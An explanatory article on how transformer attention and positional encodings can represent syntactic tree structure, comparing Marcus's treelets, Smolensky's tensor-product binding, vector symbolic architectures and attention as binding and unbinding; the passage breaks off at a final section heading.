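# How attention and positional encodings can represent tree structure in transformers

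## Sentences as trees, and the parts of a transformer

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. The words in a sentence group into phrases, and those phrases sit inside larger phrases, so linguists usually draw a sentence as a tree. A transformer has no component that stores a tree, but it has self-attention, through which each token takes in information from other tokens, and usually some source of information about each token's position. Researchers have asked how attention and position information can together represent a tree, and whether trained models work that way.

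### Two ways to draw a sentence

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) explains subject–verb agreement with the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". An English verb agrees with the head of its subject phrase, which is the noun that the rest of the phrase modifies. The head here is "keys", so the verb is plural, even though the noun right next to it, "cabinet", is singular. Linguists call an intervening noun of the opposite number, like "cabinet", an agreement attractor.

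A rule such as "agree with the nearest noun" fails on this sentence. Any rule that looks back a fixed number of words also fails, because a subject phrase can be any length. A working rule must refer to the subject phrase and its head, which are parts of a tree. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) therefore treats agreement as a standard example of the principle that "structures, not strings" organise the words of a sentence.

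There are two common ways to draw the tree. A constituent tree is built from constituents, groups of neighbouring words that act as a unit. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give one kind of evidence for such units: a whole noun phrase can stand before a verb ("three parties from Brooklyn arrive"), while many of the words inside it cannot ("from arrive"). The example sentence divides into a noun phrase, "the keys to the cabinet", and a verb phrase, "are on the table". Inside the noun phrase, "the" combines with "keys to the cabinet", which consists of "keys" and the prepositional phrase "to the cabinet", which consists of "to" and the smaller noun phrase "the cabinet". The verb phrase consists of "are" and "on the table", and the latter divides in the same way as "to the cabinet". Brackets put the whole tree on one line:

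`((the (keys (to (the cabinet)))) (are (on (the table))))`

A dependency tree contains only words and links, with no nodes for phrases. Every word except the root is linked to the word it grammatically depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the root is "are". "Keys" depends on "are" as its subject, a link that annotators label *nsubj*. "To" depends on "keys", and "cabinet" on "to". "On" depends on "are", and "table" on "on". Each "the" depends on the noun after it. (Annotation schemes differ over prepositions and forms of "to be"; this is one common choice.) "Cabinet" is one word away from "are" in the sentence but three links away in the tree, while "keys" is four words away but only one link away.

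The same sequence of words can also have more than one tree. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "old men and women". "Old" describes both the men and the women if the grouping is "old (men and women)", but only the men if it is "(old men) and women".

### Grammars and brackets

A context-free grammar is a set of rules that rewrite one symbol as a sequence of symbols. As Jurafsky and Martin define it, the grammar has a set of non-terminal symbols, which stand for categories such as "noun phrase", and a set of terminal symbols, which are the words themselves. It also has a start symbol and a set of rules of the form A → β, where A is a single non-terminal and β is any string of symbols. Four rules are enough for the subject phrase of the example:

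- NP → Det Nominal
- Nominal → Noun
- Nominal → Nominal PP
- PP → Preposition NP

NP stands for noun phrase, PP for prepositional phrase and Det for a determiner such as "the". A separate word list supplies the nouns, determiners and prepositions. The derivation starts from NP, which becomes Det Nominal. Nominal becomes Nominal PP, the remaining Nominal becomes Noun, and PP becomes Preposition NP. The new NP becomes Det Nominal and then Det Noun. The result is Det Noun Preposition Det Noun, which the word list can turn into "the keys to the cabinet". Drawing each symbol above the symbols that replaced it turns the derivation into a tree. Since an NP can contain a PP and every PP contains an NP, the rules can apply repeatedly to produce longer phrases, such as "the keys to the cabinet in the hall of the house", with no upper limit on length. Adding the rules S → NP VP and VP → Verb PP gives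 the full sentence.

Theorists often study nesting without words. A Dyck language consists of the correctly nested strings of k kinds of bracket. For round and square brackets (k = 2), its grammar is X → ε | ( X ) X | [ X ] X, where ε is the empty string and the vertical bar separates alternatives. The depth at any point in a string is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) uses the bounded Dyck language, which keeps only the strings whose depth never exceeds a limit D. With two kinds of bracket and D = 2, the language includes `( [ ] ) [ ]`. It excludes `( [ ) ]`, because the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open, and `( ( [ ] ) )`, which nests correctly but reaches depth three.

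These toy languages matter because Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that every context-free language can be obtained from a Dyck language in two steps. The first keeps only the strings that also belong to some regular language (one that a device with a fixed amount of memory can check), and the second relabels the symbols. English has patterns that resemble brackets quite closely. In "the keys that the guard lost are on the table", the subject "keys" opens a pair, "guard" opens another inside it, "lost" closes the inner pair and "are" closes the outer one. Linguists call this centre-embedding. Yao and colleagues cite corpus research in which its depth rarely exceeds three, so they argue that the bounded language is the more realistic model of human language. It is still a simplification, because every bracket is visibly an opener or a closer and most words are neither.

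### The parts of a transformer

A transformer begins by looking up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. In the model of Vaswani and colleagues, this vector has 512 entries. The embedding is the starting point of the token's residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

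Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part is a small network that processes each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position, so only attention can move information from one token to another. If the vector at "are" comes to contain information about "keys", that information arrived through attention, and the same is true for every other link in a tree.

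The attention part consists of several attention heads that run side by side (eight per layer in the original model). A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, which encodes what the token looks for; a key, which encodes what the token can be found by; and a value, which holds what the token passes on. It then computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

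Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, holding the queries, keys and values. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped. The product QKᵀ is a square table of scores, in which row i, column j holds the dot product of token i's query and token j's key, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The score is high when the query and key match. d is the number of entries in each query and key, 64 in the original model. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, so the weights in each row are positive and sum to 1. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of the values.

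Vaswani and colleagues divide the scores by √d to keep them from growing with d, the number of entries in each query and key. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance d. With d = 64, its typical size is about 8, large enough for softmax to put nearly all the weight on one token. The gradients, which are used to adjust the model's parameters during training, then become extremely small. Dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1.

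Suppose a head processes "the keys to the cabinet are", and in the row for "are" the scaled score is 4 for "keys" and 0 for the other five tokens, including "are". Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, "keys" gets a weight of 54.6/59.6, or about 92 percent, and each of the others gets under 2 percent. The head has in effect copied the value of "keys" to "are", where a later layer can use it to check the verb's number. A head produces only one average per token, so a model needs several heads to follow several relations at once. Another learned matrix converts each head's result to the full length, and the layer adds the converted result to the residual stream.

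Models differ in which tokens a head may attend to. In BERT, which is trained to fill in hidden words, every token can attend to every other token. GPT models are trained to predict the next token and have a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The mask replaces the score of every later token with minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. In a GPT model, the vector at "keys" therefore can't contain information from the verb that follows, so the model can record that the two belong together only at "are" or later.

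### Why position matters

The attention formula does not include word order. In a model with no causal mask and no positional information, a head processing "dog bites man" compares the query of "dog" with the keys of "dog", "bites" and "man". In "man bites dog" it compares the same query with the same three keys, so the weights and the resulting average are the same. Each word therefore receives the same vector in both sentences, although the sentences describe different events.

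*Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) proves the general result as follows. Let X be the table of token vectors and P a permutation matrix, which reorders the rows of a table when it multiplies it from the left. Replacing X by PX changes Q, K and V into PQ, PK and PV. The scores become PQKᵀPᵀ, the old scores with rows and columns reordered. Softmax works row by row, so the table of weights, A, becomes PAPᵀ. The output is then PAPᵀPV. Because PᵀP is the identity matrix, this equals PAV, the old output in the new order. The feed-forward part treats each token separately, so it preserves this property, and *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends the argument to all the layers by induction. Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021), in *Position Information in Transformers*, illustrate the result by comparing "the cat chases the dog" with the unordered collection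 {the, the, dog, chases, cat}, which is all the information a model without positional encodings has about the sentence.

An unordered collection of words is not enough to recover a tree. "The keys to the cabinet are old" is grammatical and "the cabinet to the keys are old" is not, but without word order, "are" would receive the same vector in both. Two copies of "the" would also receive the same vector at every layer, because they start with the same embedding and therefore have the same query. The model then could not attach one to "cabinet" and the other to "table".

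*The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) names masking and position embeddings as the two common ways to recover order. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that self-attention with a causal mask lacks the permutation symmetry. Under the mask, "dog" attends only to itself in "dog bites man" and to all three words in "man bites dog". In the first layer, the last token of a sentence still averages over everything before it as an unordered set. From the second layer on, the vector of each earlier token reflects what preceded it. A positional encoding is any device that makes a token's place in the sequence, or its distance from another token, available to attention. This is a more direct way to represent order than masking. Vaswani and colleagues, for instance, add a position-dependent vector to each embedding.

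### Represented, learned, used

"Transformers represent trees" can mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence. The weakest claim is that a transformer *can* represent a tree, meaning that some setting of its weights would do so. A researcher can prove this by writing down the weights, as Yao and colleagues did for bounded Dyck languages, but such a proof doesn't show whether training would find them. The second claim is that training *does* produce a representation of the tree. Testing this requires looking at trained models, and Yao and colleagues also ran training experiments. The third claim is that the model *uses* the tree, so that its output would change if the tree information inside it changed.

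Correct output alone is weak evidence that a model has learned a tree, because most sentences are easy to get right without one. Linzen and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older type of network that processes one word at a time, to predict whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural. Networks that received only the nouns before the verb were wrong 4 to 5 percent of the time. Their error rate rose to between 40 and 46 percent when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, so a test of grammar needs harder sentences like these.

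To find out what the internal vectors contain, researchers use a probe, a small model trained to predict a property, such as a word's depth in the tree, from the vectors of a network whose weights stay fixed. Belinkov (2021) reviews problems with this method in *Probing Classifiers*. A powerful probe may memorise the answers from its training data, and probes recover a good deal even from networks with random weights. One check, due to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on randomised labels and see how much worse it does. But even a probe that passes every check shows only that the information can be extracted from the vectors, and the network may not use it.

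Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention, which means changing an internal component or vector and measuring how the output changes. The early results that Belinkov reviews are mixed. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used a probe for the subject's number to adjust the vectors of a recurrent language model. The model got better at agreement and its general performance hardly changed, so the probe had apparently found something the model used. Elazar and colleagues deleted properties such as part of speech and syntactic dependencies from a model's vectors. They found that removing a property that a probe could easily read did not always cause a large drop in performance.

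## Treelets: Marcus's 2001 design for storing trees

Researchers were debating how a network of simple units could hold a tree long before the transformer existed. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that any theory of mind must explain why thought is structured. Someone who can think of a book on a table can also think of a table on a book, and can make either thought part of a larger one. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Gary Marcus accepted this requirement and argued that multilayer perceptrons, the most popular neural networks of the time, did not meet it. He proposed storing trees in units he called treelets.

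According to Marcus, any scheme for nested structure needs a set of basic elements and a way of combining them. The arrangement of the elements must matter, just as 12 differs from 21. A combination must also be able to serve as an element in a larger combination.

### The case against multilayer perceptrons

A multilayer perceptron passes numbers from a layer of input nodes through one or more hidden layers to a layer of output nodes, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. The feed-forward part of a transformer layer is a small network of this type. In many such models, each input node stood for a feature or a concept. Switching on the nodes for "box", "inside" and "pot" could represent either a box inside a pot or a pot inside a box. A separate node for every complete combination would remove the ambiguity, but the number of nodes would grow exponentially as the combinations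 became more complicated.

A recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, might do better, because its hidden nodes carry a trace of the words so far. Jeffrey Elman trained such a network to predict the next word and suggested that its hidden states could replace explicit trees. Marcus points to Elman's plot of those states, in which "John burns house", "Mary burns house" and "lion burns house" end at practically the same point. An end-of-sentence marker follows all three sentences, so training on prediction does little to keep their states apart. However, the plot shows only two dimensions of the hidden state, and the others may still carry information about the subject.

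Storing many facts in the same connections causes a different problem. Marcus trained a network on facts about 16 people and then on one new fact, that Aunt Esther had won the lottery. The network learned this, but it then also showed 11 of the other 15 people as winners. James McClelland and colleagues had found that a network avoids such errors if its training mixes new facts with old ones. But their demonstration rehearsed all 56 old facts with each repetition of the new one, which Marcus considers implausible as an account of human learning. His own network had only three hidden nodes, so we can't infer much about larger networks from the size of its error.

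*Relations between Variables*, the third chapter of the same book, concludes that a perceptron with several nodes per variable can represent a general rule such as "copy the input", but need not. Suppose the training examples map 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 each to itself. People infer that 1111 maps to 1111, but some networks produce 1110 because the last digit was 0 in every training example. Training may therefore fail to produce a rule that the network can represent. Feature lists have a more basic problem, because no amount of training can make three active nodes show which object is inside the other.

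### How a treelet stores a fact

The smallest part of the design is the register, a memory device that has two or more stable states and stays in one until something changes it. Marcus describes how a single node can work as a register by feeding its output back into itself. With the right connection strength, an input of 1 switches the node on, 0 switches it off, and 0.5 leaves it unchanged. A register can therefore store something after one exposure, whereas a perceptron usually needs many rounds of training. Marcus borrows an example from Ray Jackendoff and Maja Mataric, in which a driver who normally uses parking lot L but parked in lot E this morning can remember in the evening to go to lot E.

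A register set is an ordered group of registers, like the bits in a byte, and it holds the code of one simple element, such as "cat". All codes have the same length, and an element's code never changes. Marcus compares this with ASCII, which always encodes the letter A as 01000001. The code for "cat" could be arbitrary, such as the number of its entry in a mental dictionary. It could also reflect typical features of cats, such as fur and four legs, but a three-legged cat would still get the same code, because the code identifies the element "cat" and doesn't describe a particular animal.

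A treelet is a group of register sets arranged as a tree by prewired pointers, connections that exist before the treelet stores anything. Marcus assumes the mind has a large stock of empty treelets. Learning a fact means writing codes into an empty treelet or changing the codes in one already in use, so the brain doesn't have to grow new connections. He also suggests people are born with this format for storing structure, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

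His example is the fact "box inside pot", which he numbers 342. The filled treelet looks like this, with the contents of each register set in brackets:

```
Fact #342 [11010]
├── subject [10101]
│   └── box [01101]
└── predicate [10111]
    ├── relation [11110]
    │   └── inside [00011]
    └── object [11111]
        └── pot [01110]
```

The treelet has eight sets of five registers, or 40 in all. The top set holds an identifier for the whole fact. The sets for "subject", "predicate", "relation" and "object" hold codes that name the roles, and the sets at the ends of the branches hold the fillers. To store "pot inside box", the mind would take another treelet of the same shape and write the same codes for the roles and for "inside", but put 01110 under "subject" and 01101 under "object". The two facts contain the same elements in different places, a distinction the feature list could not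 make.

Five two-state registers allow only 32 codes, too few for a realistic vocabulary. Marcus quotes an estimate that the average high-school graduate knows about 60,000 words, which 16 two-state registers could cover with their 65,536 codes. The treelet for "box inside pot" would then need 128 registers, and each further element would add 16. Storage therefore grows linearly with the complexity of the fact, whereas Paul Smolensky's tensor products would, by Marcus's count, need 24.3 million nodes for a tree with five levels of embedding.

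### Sentences too large for one treelet

Marcus leaves open how treelets would store long sentences. Treelets might vary in size. Pointers between neighbouring register sets would already exist, and their state at a given moment would determine how far the treelet extends. Alternatively, every treelet might have the same fixed size, with perhaps four levels at most, and a long sentence would be split across several treelets. For example, "Lions, the scariest mammals in the jungle, often lie around doing nothing" would be stored as "lions are the scariest mammals in the jungle" and "lions often lie around doing ...".

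Shared identifiers can join treelets. If the identifier at the top of one treelet can also appear at the end of a branch in another, one fact can contain another. Codes for individuals can link treelets in a similar way. In a later chapter, Marcus gives each known individual an arbitrary code, such as "cat #32" for Bill Clinton's cat Socks. Recording that Socks is hiding in a cabinet in the Lincoln Bedroom then takes three treelets: cat #32 is hiding in cabinet #254, cabinet #254 is in room #128, and room #128 is named the Lincoln Bedroom. A search starting from the cat can follow the shared codes to the name of the room.

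Splitting a sentence up like this can lose part of its tree. "The keys that belong to the cabinet are on the table" and "the keys that are on the table belong to the cabinet" would both be stored as the same two facts about the keys. Unless some further code records which fact came from the main clause, there is no way to tell which sentence was stored. That loss is acceptable in a memory for facts but not in a parser, which has to work out the tree of the sentence itself.

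Human memory seems to lose information of this kind. Marcus cites a 1971 experiment by John Bransford and Jeffery Franks, in which people were not very good at recalling the exact order and structure of complex sentences. Participants sometimes found a new sentence that combined elements of several earlier ones more familiar than a sentence they had heard. A store of small treelets would explain this, because the new sentence would match units already in memory. But any memory that keeps the gist of what people hear and discards the wording should produce the same result, so the result does not favour treelets in particular.

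Some cases point the other way. People can recite a verse of "The House That Jack Built" with about a dozen nested clauses. Marcus suggests that they may rebuild the verse from its rhythm and from common sense (it can't be the maiden who was "all shaven and shorn") without storing the whole tree. He does not choose between the two possibilities.

### Semantic networks, synchrony and shared connections

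Treelets draw most on semantic networks, which give each concept a single node and join the nodes with labelled links. For example, a link labelled "is-a" runs from "Fido" to "dog". In the simplest version, "John bought apples yesterday" and "John bought pears last week" share nodes, so the network doesn't record which purchase happened when. Adding a separate node for each proposition solves this, but the brain would then have to build links between arbitrary nodes almost as soon as a person heard a new fact, and Marcus knew of no mechanism that could do this. The brain could instead have all the connections already in place, but he estimated that each unit would then need hundreds of thousands of them. Even highly connected neurons have only thousands or tens of thousands.

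In the treelet design, "cat" is a pattern that any register set can hold, so storing a new fact about cats means copying that pattern, not adding a link. The copies also limit damage. If one node stood for "grandmother", losing it could wipe out everything a person knew about her, while losing one treelet would remove one fact. Marcus says neither advantage is completely compelling.

Temporal synchrony binds a filler to a role by having their nodes fire at the same time. In "Sam sold a book", the nodes for "Sam" and "seller" fire together, and the nodes for "book" and "thing sold" fire together at a different point in the cycle. Researchers typically estimate that such a system could keep fewer than ten of these phases distinct. Marcus argues that this rules it out as a store for the millions of facts in long-term memory. The scheme also has only one level of binding. If "book" and "table"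 both fire at the same time as the same role, the system can't distinguish a book on a table from a table on a book. Treelets have neither limit, though Marcus allows that the brain might use synchrony for short-term memory and treelets for long-term memory.

The network in the lottery experiment was superpositional, meaning that it stored all its facts in one shared set of connections. Treelets keep each fact in its own registers, so a new fact about Aunt Esther cannot alter what is stored about anyone else, but they do not generalise by themselves. David Rumelhart and Peter Todd built a superpositional network which, after training on the fact that an emu is a bird, also correctly answered that an emu has feathers and wings. After it learned that a penguin is a bird that cannot fly, it gave penguins gills and scales as well as feathers. A store of treelets would produce neither the correct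 inferences nor the errors. To conclude that penguins have gizzards, a separate device would have to find the facts that penguins are birds and that birds have gizzards, and then apply a rule to them.

Marcus presents the separation as an advantage, and it is one for isolated facts. But it leaves much of the work to a device he does not describe. The comparison with superpositional networks is therefore uneven, because those networks had to store facts and generalise from them with the same mechanism.

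### Finding and using what is stored

Marcus raises the worry that computers rarely store information as a large collection of small trees, as his proposal requires. A standard computer would have to check the trees one at a time, which is slow. He proposes searching the treelets in parallel instead. A central executive broadcasts a request, every treelet compares it with its own contents, and those that match respond. The executive then collects the responses and selects among them. Marcus compares this to eBay, where an offer goes out to everyone, interested buyers respond, and a simple rule picks the highest bidder.

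A request for the box's container could specify "box" as the subject and "inside" as the relation, and the treelet for fact 342 would return "pot". This is similar to how an attention head compares one token's query with the keys of many tokens at once. To handle such requests, each treelet has to be a simple processor as well as a memory.

Marcus says that he has dealt only with what treelets can represent, and that he leaves "entirely open" how a brain could carry out operations on them. He therefore doesn't explain, for example, how the words of a sentence get into the right register sets as a person hears them. He suggests only that the machinery probably resembles a telephone switching network that always switches a set of parallel connections together. The connections have to be parallel because a code is meaningful only as a whole. *Relations between Variables* explains that digital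 computers likewise copy a variable by copying each of its bits into the corresponding bit of the destination.

Marcus also does not establish how neurons would implement the registers from which he builds trees. He assumes that one of several ideas will turn out to be right. These include cells that feed back into themselves and changes in gene activity inside a single neuron. He knew of no evidence on whether registers in the brain, if they exist, have two states or more. The chapter does not include a simulation of treelets, and the book's conclusion calls its suggestions about neural implementation "merely speculative".

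Marcus also admits that treelets, like semantic networks, can be ambiguous. A node that points to "telephone" and "black" might mean "black telephone", "all telephones are black" or "all black telephones", and the format does not specify which. Treelets can express almost anything, so the design yields few predictions about which structures people store. It shows that a system of registers can represent trees, but it is not direct evidence that brains contain one.

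### A version in binary algebra

In *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, a preprint dated May 2026, Chuma, Otsuka and Sato try to supply some of the missing parts. They recast treelets in hyperdimensional computing, which represents every item as a long string of numbers, in this case zeros and ones. They recommend VaCoAl, a system they designed themselves.

Its basic operation is exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which compares two strings digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Using XOR with the same string twice restores the original. To bind a filler F, such as "box", to a role R, such as "subject", Chuma and colleagues compute

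Bind(R, F) = R ⊕ shift(F)

where the shift moves the digits of F along by one place, with an adjustment if a 1 would fall off the end. If R is 1011 and F is 0110, the shift turns F into 1100, and 1011 ⊕ 1100 is 0111. Anyone who knows R can recover the filler: 0111 ⊕ 1011 is 1100, and shifting back gives 0110. A structure with several roles is the XOR of all its bindings, so it takes up no more space than a single binding.

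In this version, a register set becomes a block of the long string, and a treelet becomes a group of blocks. Each block has its own primitive polynomial, a formula that determines how the system scrambles the block's digits. The polynomials stay fixed while the contents change, so Chuma and colleagues treat them as the treelet's identity. An empty treelet still has its polynomials, but its contents are set to zero.

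The preprint reports no experiment. Chuma and colleagues support their proposal with their companion preprints, neuroscience from other laboratories, and tables that match features of treelets with features of VaCoAl. One cited finding is that branches of some human cortical neurons respond strongly to moderate input and weakly to weak or strong input, which resembles XOR. They propose that a circuit in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, works similarly to VaCoAl. They acknowledge that neurons could recover fillers only approximately, that the biological counterpart of choosing a polynomial is unknown, and that other algebras might suit treelets too. They leave running Marcus's own test cases on the system for future work.

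There is also a problem in the algebra. Chuma and colleagues state that the string for "book" in the inner role and "table" in the outer role differs from the string for the reverse. Written out with their formulas, the two strings are:

- Inner ⊕ shift(Book) ⊕ Outer ⊕ shift(Table)
- Inner ⊕ shift(Table) ⊕ Outer ⊕ shift(Book)

XOR gives the same result in any order, so these are the same string, and the formulas as printed can't distinguish "the book on the table" from "the table on the book." Shifting the filler by a different number of places for each role would fix this case.

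Chuma and colleagues also use an example from Marcus, an imaginary soap opera in which Amy loves Billy, Billy loves Clara, and so on through eight people until Henry loves Amy. They combine all eight facts into one string. The codes for "lover" and "beloved" each enter that string eight times, and each person's shifted code enters it twice, so everything cancels and the string consists entirely of zeros. With a different shift for each role, the string would generally not be all zeros, but it would be the same for any circle of love that includes all eight, because everyone in the circle is once a lover and once a beloved. Eight separate treelets avoid this problem because each one records a single lover and the person they love.

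## Tensor products: binding words to places in a tree by multiplication

Eleven years before Marcus's book, Paul Smolensky proposed a different answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Most networks that stored structured data at the time gave each place its own group of units, such as one group for the first letter of a word and another for the second. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Smolensky calls these groups registers and considers them "hardly natural or desirable" in a neural network. In his design, the whole tree is one pattern of activity, and every unit can help to store every word. To keep the words distinct, he gives each word and each place a code, then multiplies the word's code by the code for its place.

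### Binding and unbinding

The places are again roles and the items are fillers, and each has a vector. The tensor product of a filler vector f and a role vector r, written f ⊗ r, is a table whose entry in row i, column j is fᵢrⱼ. (For two vectors, this is also called the outer product.) Each table represents one binding, and the sum of the tables represents the whole structure.

Take the tree [John sleeps], in which "John" fills the left branch and "sleeps" the right. The vectors can be almost anything, for example:

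- John = (1, 2) and sleeps = (3, 1)
- left = (1, 0) and right = (1, 1)

```
John ⊗ left     sleeps ⊗ right     [John sleeps]
   1  0             3  3               4  3
   2  0       +     1  1        =      3  1
```

If the two words change places, the sum has rows (4, 1) and (3, 2), so the representation does distinguish the two orders.

To get a filler back, Smolensky multiplies the table by the role's dual vector, which has a dot product of 1 with that role and 0 with every other role in the structure. The dual of "left" is (1, −1). Its dot products with the rows of the table are 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which give the vector for "John", (1, 2). The dual of "right" is (0, 1), and it gives (3, 1), the vector for "sleeps". This works because (f ⊗ r) multiplied by a vector u equals f times the number r · u, so the dual vector multiplies the filler of its own role by 1 and the others by 0.

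Dual vectors exist as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors with N entries therefore allow exact recovery for at most N roles. A network could skip the duals and multiply by the role vector itself, but with "left" this gives (4, 3), which is "John" plus "sleeps". Smolensky calls the unwanted part an intrusion. Intrusions don't occur if the role vectors are orthogonal, meaning the dot product of any two different role vectors is zero.

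With more roles than entries, recovery gets worse gradually. Smolensky shows that for random role vectors of length 1, the expected intrusion of one role into another shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The number of bindings the table can hold grows with √N, if the limit is the point where the total expected intrusion is as large as the correct filler. His formula gives about 13 bindings for N = 100 and about 126 for N = 10,000. These estimates are conservative because they add up the sizes of errors that would partly cancel. Smolensky and two colleagues later suggested that the gradual decline might match how people's performance declines on complex structures, but Marcus found no evidence that it does.

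### A tree inside a tree

In [C [A B]], the right branch holds another tree. Smolensky (2012), in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, handles this by multiplying role vectors together. A is the left child of the right child, so its role is left ⊗ right, and the tree becomes

C ⊗ left + A ⊗ left ⊗ right + B ⊗ right ⊗ right

The last two terms are the tree [A B] bound to the role "right". Each is a three-dimensional block of numbers, while C ⊗ left is a two-dimensional table, so the network needs a separate set of units for each depth.

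Suppose A and B have the vectors used above for "John" and "sleeps", and call their combined table M. Binding M to "right", (1, 1), produces two copies of M, one for each entry of the role vector. Multiplying by the dual of "right", (0, 1), weights the first copy by 0 and the second by 1, which returns M. Multiplying by the dual of "left", (1, −1), gives M − M, a table of zeros, because the left branch has no subtree. The same two duals then recover A and B from M.

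Extracting a branch and joining two trees are both linear operations, so a network can do each in one step by multiplying by a fixed matrix. Smolensky points out that multiplying by the dual vector of a word, instead of that of a role, gives the word's position in the tree, also in one step. If the word appears more than once, the result is the sum of its roles.

### How many nodes a tree needs

Marcus overestimates the number of nodes that Smolensky's trees need. He assumes ten nodes for each filler and three for each role, and computes (10 × 3)⁵ = 24.3 million nodes for five levels of embedding. This calculation multiplies in a new ten-node filler at every level. In Smolensky's 1990 article, the only fillers in a tree are the atoms at the ends of the branches. A phrase is the sum of the bindings of its words, so it has no separate code to multiply in. Each term of the sum therefore contains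 one filler vector and, in the 2012 construction, one role vector per level. The fifth level needs 10 × 3⁵ = 2,430 nodes, and levels one to five need 3,630 in total.

Marcus's own description of [C [A B]] agrees with the smaller count. He forms the tensor for [A B] and multiplies it by the code for the right subtree, which makes it three times as large, not thirty. Smolensky discusses another scheme in which, unlike with tree positions, an item's role is defined by its neighbours, so filler codes do multiply each other. For example, the vowel in "weed" has the role "between w and d", and the code for the vowel in that role is the product of the codes for all three sounds.

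The objection still holds in a weaker form, because the growth is exponential in depth. Each level multiplies the count by three, so the tenth level alone would take 590,490 nodes. Using two nodes per role would reduce this to 10,240 and still keep "left" and "right" independent. No exact scheme of this kind can do better, because the number of possible positions doubles with every level and each position needs its own dimension. Most of that space stays empty. For example, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", bracketed as in the first section, has nine words and reaches the fifth level, where it fills two of the 32 positions. Treelets avoid this because their storage grows only linearly. Smolensky lists the "potentially prohibitive growth" in the number of units among the problems he had not solved.

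### Circular convolution: a fixed size, at the price of noise

Tony Plate, whom Marcus credits with the point about exponential growth, proposed to bind by circular convolution, which keeps every vector the same length. For a filler (a, b, c) and a role (x, y, z), the result is

(ax + bz + cy, ay + bx + cz, az + by + cx)

Each of the three entries is the sum of three of the nine products from the outer product. Since the result is again a vector with three entries, it can serve as the filler in another binding, so a tree of any depth takes up no more space than a single word.

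Three sums can't preserve nine separate products, so recovery is only approximate. To unbind, the network convolves the stored vector with an approximate inverse of the role (the same entries in a different order). The result is the filler plus noise, and a clean-up memory finds the known word that matches it best. If the entries are random with variance 1/n, where n is the length of the vectors, the dot product of the noisy result with the correct word is about 1. With any other word it is close to 0, with a typical error of roughly √(k/n) when the vector stores k bindings. For nine bindings and 1,000 entries, that error is about 0.1, so the correct word usually has the largest dot product. Recovery is harder in deeper trees because each role on the path to a word generally adds noise.

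Like XOR, circular convolution ignores order, so the left child of a right child has the same role as the right child of a left child. The trees [[A B] [C D]] and [[A C] [B D]] would then have identical encodings. Shuffling the entries of one vector in a fixed way before each binding prevents this. Gayler calls schemes of this kind vector symbolic architectures and traces them all to Smolensky's tensor products. The binary codes of Chuma and colleagues follow the same approach.

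### Attention as binding and unbinding

For an attention head with query q, keys kⱼ and values vⱼ, leaving out the softmax and the constant √d gives the output

Σⱼ (q · kⱼ) vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼ ⊗ kⱼ) q

The right-hand side is Smolensky's method. The head binds each value to its key by an outer product, adds up the bindings, and unbinds by multiplying the sum by the query. With "left" and "right" as keys, "John" and "sleeps" as values, and (1, −1) as the query, the head returns "John" exactly as before.

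Smolensky had already noted that adding up bindings in this way is formally identical to Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows by the product of the activities at its two ends. His table of bindings is the same as a table of connection strengths from role units to filler units.

A head looks up a place in a tree only if its keys and queries carry information about such places. The identity alone does not imply that they do. A learned matrix computes the keys from the tokens' vectors, and the keys may instead encode a word's spelling or its distance from the start of the text.

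With the query (1, −1), the scores are 1 for "John" and 0 for "sleeps", which softmax turns into weights of 73 and 27 percent. The output is about (1.54, 1.73), a mixture of the two words. Softmax weights are never negative or exactly zero, so the head can't cancel an unwanted filler as the dual vector does, but a longer query can make the filler's weight tiny. The query (10, −10) gives scores of 10 and 0, and the output matches "John" to within about a ten-thousandth.

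In exchange, the query only has to score clearly highest on the right key and no longer has to score zero on the others. For example, twelve keys of length 1 in two dimensions could point to the hours on a clock face. Exact unbinding with dual vectors could handle only two of them. In a softmax head, a query of length 50 pointing to three o'clock scores 50 on that key and about 43 on its neighbours, so the key gets over 99 percent of the weight. The same is true for the other eleven hours. *Hebbian learning the local structure of language* (2025) cites work that recasts the transformer as a modern Hopfield network, a type of memory that retrieves stored patterns and can have exponential capacity.

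This capacity requires more memory, because the softmax makes the head compare the query with each key separately, so the head must keep every key and value. Without the softmax, it could add each new binding to one table of fixed size and discard the key and value. In this respect ordinary attention is closer to a bank of treelets, each holding its own contents, than to Smolensky's single table. But the layer then adds the outputs of all its heads into one vector in the residual stream, which again raises the problem of keeping fillers separate.

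### A transformer with role vectors

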